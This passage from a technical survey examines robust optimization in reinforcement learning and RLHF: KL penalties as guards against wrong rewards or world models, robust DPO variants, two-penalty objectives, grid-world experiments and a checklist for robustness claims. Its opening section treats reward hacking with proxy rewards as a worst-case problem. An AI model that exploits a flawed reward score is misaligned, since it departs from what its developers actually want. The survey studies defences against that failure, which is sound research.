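Pessimistic reward methods are the closest to the KL penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* lets the adversary choose any true reward that has a given correlation ρ with the score under the reference policy, a condition it takes from Laidlaw and colleagues. Suppose a policy raises the average score by s standard deviations, and let χ² be Σ π²/π0 − 1, computed over visits. In the worst case, the true reward improves by

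ρs − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − s²)

standard deviations. With ρ = 0.8 and s = 1, this is 0.2 when χ² = 2 and −0.05 when χ² = 3, so a policy that moves further for the same gain in score loses its guarantee of improvement. The formula measures improvement over the reference policy, so it doesn't matter if the score overstates every response equally.

A simpler approach is to train several reward models and use the lowest score for each response. The adversary can then choose only among those models' rewards. If all the models were trained on feedback from people who overlooked the same drawback, none of those rewards accounts for it.

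Other methods let the adversary change the preference data. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the prompts and responses fixed and lets the adversary change only how often people prefer one response to the other, within a chi-squared ball. If 80% of people prefer the first response and the radius is 0.25, the adversary can lower this to 60%. Under the usual model of preferences, where the log odds equal the difference in reward, the fitted difference falls from 1.39 to 0.41. The agent becomes less confident in the comparison, even though the adversary does not change the reward directly. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) contrasts this approach with methods that let the adversary shift prompts, responses and preferences together, which it describes as more conservative and requiring more computation.

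In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), the adversary changes the mix of prompts. Suppose 90% of prompts are about coding, with an average loss of 0.2, and 10% are about medicine, with an average loss of 1. If the adversary can move 10 percentage points of probability, it shifts them from coding to medicine, and the overall average loss rises from 0.28 to 0.36. This adversary resembles Hansen and Sargent's nature, but the method doesn't protect against wrong beliefs about what a tool will do.

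*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes these data-based methods in one general form and points out that the shape of the set matters as well as its radius. It also warns that preference labels can be systematically wrong.

### Reading the KL ball as a worst case

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) interpret the policy's own KL ball as a set of worst-case distributions. They argue that DPO is therefore already robust to low-quality data in the reference model, and that a smaller penalty weight makes it more robust by allowing a larger ball.

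Their objective takes the maximum of expected reward over the ball, so the agent picks the best policy in it. This doesn't support the worst-case reading, in which an adversary would pick the policy and the objective would take a minimum. For the coin with τ = 1, the maximum version gives 1.478 and the minimum version gives 1.322, compared with the coin's average of 1.4.

Their experiments do show that a smaller weight can help. They added poor responses to the reference model's data and left the later preference data unchanged. When the reference model's data contained only poor responses, a weight of 0.01 did better than 0.1 on a film-review task. We should expect this when the reference policy is bad and the reward is good. Suppose π0 gives a good response, scored 1, only 10% of the time and a poor one, scored 0, the rest of the time. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the chance of the good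 response from 23% to 99.96%. If the scores were reversed, the same change would lower it from 4% to almost zero. A smaller weight protects against a bad reference policy by making the result depend more on the reward, which reduces protection against a bad reward.

Wu and colleagues also propose a new method, Dr. DPO, to handle preference labels that are the wrong way round. Its loss is

−β′ log E[e^(h/β′)]

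where h is the log-likelihood of a labelled pair, so it is higher when the policy fits the pair well. The positive sign in the exponent again indicates a maximum. In their own example, one correctly labelled pair has h = −0.1 and one mislabelled pair has h = −1. With β′ = 0.1, the method gives the first pair a weight of about 2 and the second almost none. A worst-case adversary would do the opposite and concentrate on the pair with the larger loss.

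Dr. DPO is closer to robust statistics, where an analyst discounts suspicious data points, than to worst-case optimization. That can be appropriate when many labels are wrong, but it may also discount pairs that are correct but hard to fit. When Wu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a dialogue dataset, Dr. DPO's win rate was 61.65%, against 49.00% for DPO. Oddly, Dr. DPO did worse with no reversed labels, at 56.67%, so these win rates may be quite noisy.

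### Training without the penalty

Some current fine-tuning recipes leave out the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues improved a model's reasoning with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from training on long chains of reasoning, arguing that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the penalty as typical when the reward comes from a learned model. We therefore can't assume that a model was trained with the penalty without checking its recipe.

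As τ approaches zero, the robust set shrinks until it contains only rewards at least as high as the score for every response that π0 can produce. The guarantee is then only that the model does at least as well as its score if the score never overstates the reward. That may be acceptable when a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, though one that checks only the answer can miss other faults in the response. Dropping the penalty is riskier with a learned reward model, as the fall from 16.37 to 9.16 in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment suggests.

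Developers can still calculate a guarantee after training, because the inequality behind it holds for every policy, however it was trained. To do this, they estimate the final model's divergence from π0 by averaging the log ratio over the model's responses. Suppose training without a penalty raises the average score by 5 and ends at a divergence of 20. For rewards in the robust set for τ = 0.1, the model is guaranteed to score at least 3 above the reference policy's original score. For the larger set at τ = 1, the guaranteed minimum is 15 below that score. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective discourages the model from diverging further and weakening both guarantees.

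## Building an objective that guards against both

A policy penalty protects the agent against a wrong reward but not against wrong probabilities in its world model, and a belief penalty does the opposite. A designer can guard against both errors by putting both penalties into one objective, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did in 2016. One KL term keeps the policy close to a reference policy, and a second keeps nature's model close to the agent's own beliefs.

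They write the two weights as 1/α and 1/β. In the notation used so far, τ = 1/α and, for a pessimistic agent with negative β, θ = −1/β. They justify the policy term by the agent's limited computing power and don't mention a reward adversary, but by duality the term is equivalent to having one.

### One penalty for each player

For a single decision, write q_a for the agent's probabilities after action a, and p_a for the ones nature substitutes. The agent maximizes over π

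Σ π(a) min over p_a of { E_p_a[u] + θ KL(p_a‖q_a) } − τ KL(π‖π0)

The solution works from the inside out. Nature's problem gives each action a cautious value, the soft minimum from before:

W(a) = −θ log E_q_a[e^(−u/θ)]

The agent then treats W as its reward and takes a soft maximum:

V = τ log Σ π0(a) e^(W(a)/τ)

Its policy is proportional to π0(a) e^(W(a)/τ).

The two guarantees add up. Suppose the score overstates each action's payoff by Δ(a), with Δ inside the KL robust set, and the true probabilities are p_a. Applying the belief guarantee to each action and the reward guarantee to the whole policy shows that the agent earns at least

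V − θ Σ π(a) KL(p_a‖q_a)

Errors in an action's odds lower the guarantee only in proportion to how often the agent takes that action.

In Grau-Moya and colleagues' version, q_a is a belief about which model is true, and nature distorts that belief. To fit the running example into their scheme, we can treat "Risky wins" and "Risky loses" as the two candidate models, with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2. An agent with τ = θ = 1 then plays Risky 8% of the time. This result depends heavily on the choice of candidates. If they are instead the three models with losing chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, nature can't raise the overall chance of losing above 0.3, and the same agent plays Risky 66% of the time.

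### Safe and Risky with both penalties

The table compares agents that use both penalties with agents that use only the policy penalty. The last two columns give average earnings, first if the model is right and then if Risky really loses half the time.

| Agent | Value of Risky | Chance of playing Risky | Earnings at 80/20 | Earnings at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1, full trust in the model | 1.80 | 0.69 | 1.55 | 0.31 |
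| τ = 1, θ = 5 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 1.42 | 0.48 |
| τ = 1, θ = 1 | −1.40 | 0.08 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| τ = 4, full trust in the model | 1.80 | 0.55 | 1.44 | 0.45 |
| τ = 8.5, full trust in the model | 1.80 | 0.52 | 1.42 | 0.48 |

Raising τ alone can never push the chance of Risky below one half. Lowering θ can, because it changes which action looks better.

The second and last agents behave identically here only because of the particular gamble. If we replace Risky with a sure payment of 1.8, the agent with θ = 5 goes back to choosing that option 69% of the time, while the agent with τ = 8.5 still chooses it 52% of the time.

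We can check the joint guarantee for τ = 1 and θ = 5, where V = 1.05. Suppose the true odds are 60/40 and the score also has errors within the limit, overrating Safe by 0.25 and underrating Risky by 0.34. The guarantee is 1.05 − 5 × 0.52 × 0.105 = 0.77, and the agent earns 0.85.

The two protections can also conflict. With θ = 1, raising τ from 1 to 4 increases the chance of Risky from 8% to 35%, because the stronger policy penalty keeps the agent closer to the reference policy π0, which plays Risky half the time. Earnings at 50/50 odds fall from 0.92 to 0.65. A designer who wants a large τ and a small θ therefore needs a reference policy that rarely plays Risky. If π0 played Risky only 10% of the time, the agent with τ = 4 and θ = 1 would play it 6% of the time.

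### Longer tasks and the grid world

In a task with many steps, the agent needs the value of the next state before it can value an action. Let G_m(s,a) be the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, if model m is true. Grau-Moya and colleagues start with a value of zero for every state and repeat two updates:

1. For each action, compute W(s,a) = −θ log Σ μ(m) e^(−G_m(s,a)/θ), where μ(m) is the agent's belief in model m.
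2. For each state, compute V(s) = τ log Σ π0(a|s) e^(W(s,a)/τ).

They prove that this converges to a unique answer. Neither update can enlarge an error in the values, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, 66 rounds bring every value within 0.01 of the correct one. The average over models, which can be a high-dimensional integral, takes the most computation.

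Extreme weights recover familiar planners:

| τ | θ | What the agent does | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| near zero | very large | Maximizes expected return, averaged over its beliefs | Always Risky |
| near zero | near zero | Plans for the worst model it thinks possible | Always Safe |
| near zero | moderate | Picks the action with the best multiplier value | Safe at θ = 4, Risky at θ = 5 |
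| 1 | very large | Ordinary soft optimization | Risky 69% of the time |
| very large | any | Copies the reference policy | Risky 50% of the time |

If the agent is certain of one model, θ has no effect in their scheme, because nature has no other model to shift belief towards.

Their experiment puts an agent in a grid with walls, holes and "chance tiles". The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into a hole, and both send it back to the start. An ordinary step gives -0.01. A chance tile pushes the agent onto a neighbouring tile at random. The agent doesn't know the probabilities and starts with a uniform belief about them. The reference policy gives all available moves equal probability.

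Grau-Moya and colleagues solved the grid for two policy weights and two attitudes to the unknown tiles, with |θ| = 0.0025, which is close to assuming the worst or the best. The agents preferred these routes:

| | Pessimistic about the model | Optimistic about the model |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.33 | Broad upper corridor | Broad lower corridor |
| τ = 0.09 | Narrow upper corridor, with no chance tiles | Narrow lower corridor, across two chance tiles |

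The softer agents avoid narrow corridors because their own random moves could drop them into a hole. The pessimistic agents go up because they expect the chance tiles to push them somewhere bad. So the two weights control different things, as the theory predicts. The paper also tests each policy in a friendly and an unfriendly version of the grid, where each chance tile pushes the agent in one direction 99.9% of the time. But it presents these runs as maps of where the agents went, without comparing returns, so it's hard to tell how much the pessimism helped.

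In a second experiment, the agent updated its beliefs and replanned whenever it entered a chance tile. A larger τ made it explore more but could lower its long-run reward. Optimism also encouraged exploration, and its effect faded as the agent learned the real probabilities. Too much optimism, however, made the agent persist with bad routes early on. The experiment tested only optimistic agents, so it doesn't show how a pessimistic agent would perform while learning, when it might avoid the tiles it needs to try.

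### Why one weight won't do

Setting τ = θ simplifies the objective but forces a designer who trusts the score to distrust the model, and vice versa. This is because a small τ means the designer trusts the score, while a small θ means the designer distrusts the model.

In the running example, an agent with a shared weight of 0.25 almost never plays Risky. At a weight of 1 it plays Risky 8% of the time, and at 20, 51%. No shared weight gets it much above 51%, but a designer who trusts the odds and has moderate doubts about the score would want something like the 69% policy.

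Giving α and β the same sign as well is worse, because setting α = β = 1 in Grau-Moya and colleagues' notation produces the inference agent that assumes good luck.

The two weights need separate evidence, because records of wins and losses can help set θ but not τ. Both weights also depend on how the designer writes the rewards. Ortega and colleagues show that you can change every weight in a decision tree, even from positive to negative, and adjust the rewards so that the best choices stay the same. So the designer has to settle the rewards before anyone can judge from "θ = 5" how cautious an agent is.

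### When nature moves

Grau-Moya and colleagues let nature pick a separate distortion for each action, so nature can respond to the action the agent draws. If nature must instead commit to one set of odds before the draw, an agent with τ = 1 and θ = 1 plays Risky 24.5% of the time instead of 8%. At θ = 5 the chance is about 52% either way, so a designer with mild doubts about the odds can probably ignore the timing.

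Grand-Clément connects this choice to the sets used in robust MDPs. If each action's transition probabilities can vary separately, the problem is equivalent to a game in which the agent moves first and nature responds. If they can only vary together within a state, it is equivalent to a game in which both move at once. The right choice depends on whether the error can change in response to the agent's actions. It can if a saboteur is watching the agent, but not if it comes from a mistake in last year's data.

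### When both errors happen at once

Suppose Risky's chance of losing might be as high as 0.25, and the score might leave out a cost of up to 0.6. Either error alone leaves Risky's mean at 1.2 or more, so Risky still beats Safe. Together they lower it to 0.9, and Safe wins. The designer has to decide whether that combination is plausible. Derman and colleagues, for instance, add their penalties for rewards and transitions together, which assumes that both errors can be at their worst at the same time.

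Errors can also multiply. Suppose the score understates how bad a loss is, and losing at Risky should score −9. This error alone lowers Risky's mean by 1.2. If the odds are really 50/50, that error alone lowers the mean by 1.8. Together they lower it by 4.8, because the agent suffers the larger loss more often. To use the joint guarantee here, we would have to measure the reward error at the true odds, where it is 3 rather than 1.2.

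This multiplication also makes the computation harder. Grand-Clément shows that when rewards depend on the next state and their errors are tied to errors in the transitions, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard in general. The difficulty goes away if rewards don't depend on the next state, which Grand-Clément says most papers on joint uncertainty assume. It also goes away if the rewards and transitions for each action vary in separate sets.

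When rewards and transitions have separate uncertainty sets, the reward side can be very simple. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that, for the sets it studies, the worst reward is the score minus a fixed margin, whatever the policy. The worst transitions still depend on the policy, through the values of the states it can reach. A margin covers pure cuts in reward, which the KL reward set leaves out. If the designer suspects that the score overstates Risky's payoffs by at most 1.2, subtracting 1.2 from them before applying the two penalties covers that error, but someone has to supply the 1.2.

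### Recent algorithms

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, combine an entropy bonus on the policy with a worst case over transition models, for robots and other tasks with continuous actions. Nature gets a KL budget δ for each state and action instead of paying a price. The value of an action is its reward plus γ times

max over θ of { −θ log E[e^(−V(s')/θ)] − θδ }

This is the multiplier formula again, except that the algorithm finds the θ that fits the budget. Solving for θ separately at every state and action would be slow, so the algorithm trains one function to supply all the values. This cuts training time by more than 80% compared with an earlier robust method. Across five simulated tasks with disturbances, the method earned up to 9.8 times as much reward as the ordinary algorithm with the same entropy bonus.

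Cui and colleagues hold the reward fixed and describe the entropy bonus as a way to encourage exploration. By duality, the bonus also gives some protection against altered rewards, but their experiments aren't meant to measure this protection.

Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) handle both errors explicitly in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*. Their planner searches a tree of possible futures and, at each node, uses the worst reward distribution within one budget and the worst transitions within another. They prove that its value estimates converge at the same rate as an ordinary tree search's, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulated runs.

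Their experiments, however, change only the transitions. One, on when to exercise a stock option, is labeled "reward robustness", but it varies the probability that the price rises. This is a useful test of how the method handles a wrong world model, but it leaves the reward half of the method untested.

Their results on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole, need some care too. The planners assumed a slip rate of 0.3:

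| Planner | Success at a slip rate of 0.3 | Success at a slip rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 7% |
| Robust, chi-squared set | 35% | 18% |
| Robust, Wasserstein set | 32% | 20% |

The robust planners do much better in both columns, whether the model is right or wrong. But when it is wrong, they lose at least as large a share of their success as the other planners do, so most of their advantage seems to come from making better plans in general.

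### An adversary over the agent's valuations

*Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (Qi, 2025) pairs nature with a different second adversary. In its continuous-control setting, V(x) is the expected future loss from state x, and the gradient ∇V shows how that loss changes as the state moves. In the usual Hansen–Sargent version, nature adds a push h to the system and incurs a penalty of |h|²/(2η), where η corresponds to 1/θ. Its best push is ησᵀ∇V, where σ measures how strongly random shocks move the state, so nature pushes hardest where shocks are strong and V changes quickly with the state.

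This assumes that the agent knows ∇V exactly. An agent that has learned V with a neural network may have the slope badly wrong, so Qi lets the adversary also tilt the gradient by any amount up to ε. When ε is small, this adds

ε |f + ησσᵀ∇V|

to the running cost, where f is the state's expected drift. The expression inside the bars is the drift after nature's push, so the agent pays more for being in fast-moving situations, where a misjudged slope does more damage. With a drift of 2 and ε = 0.1, the extra cost is 0.2 per unit of time.

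In linear-quadratic problems, a Hansen–Sargent agent has a quadratic value function and a linear decision rule. Qi shows that both properties fail for any ε above zero.

The valuation adversary resembles the reward adversary, since both leave the world's dynamics unchanged and alter what the agent thinks things are worth. But the agent can misjudge the slopes of the value function even when its reward and model are both perfect. A wrong reward would also change those slopes, though the method doesn't connect ε to how wrong the reward might be.

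Qi tested a learning algorithm based on this penalty on a pendulum, with ten random seeds. It learned much more steadily than the standard algorithm, whose performance repeatedly collapsed. When Qi added noise to the trained agents' actions, the standard algorithm's average performance declined slightly less, although its results varied widely between seeds. So the penalty, which guards against misjudged slopes, didn't clearly protect against noise in the actions. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because its penalty used the pendulum's true dynamics.

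### What a robustness claim should report

A reader should be able to find five things in any claim that an agent is robust:

1. **The quantity that varies.** Names are a poor guide. Cui and colleagues point out that an algorithm from 2019 has almost the same name as theirs, but uses KL to hold the policy near earlier behaviour in a single, fixed world. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) likewise treats robustness to altered inputs as "orthogonal" to uncertainty about dynamics.
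2. **The set of allowed changes.** *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) warns that results for other sets may not apply to KL sets, even when both concern transitions.
3. **The reference point.** This means the policy, score or model from which the changes start, and whether it stays fixed during training.
4. **The guarantee.** It should be a number or formula, with separate terms for separate sources of error. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, do this by separating errors in the learned values, uncertainty about the nominal model and the effect of regularizing the policy.
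5. **A test that changes that quantity.** It should also include results with no change, so that readers can tell robustness from better performance overall.

For the agent with τ = 1 and θ = 5, the report would look like this:

| | Reward | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity that varies | Average payoff of each action | Risky's chance of losing |
| Set | Changes with Σ π0 e^Δ ≤ 1, which excludes pure cuts | Any chance of losing, with a weaker guarantee further from 0.2 |
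| Reference point | Scores of 1 and 1.8, and a coin toss between the actions | 80/20 odds |
| Guarantee | At least 1.05 if the odds are right | At least 1.05 − 2.6 × KL(p‖q), even with reward errors in the set |
| Test | Raise one action's payoffs, cut the other's, and score the same policy again | Run the same policy with losing chances from 0.2 to 0.5 |
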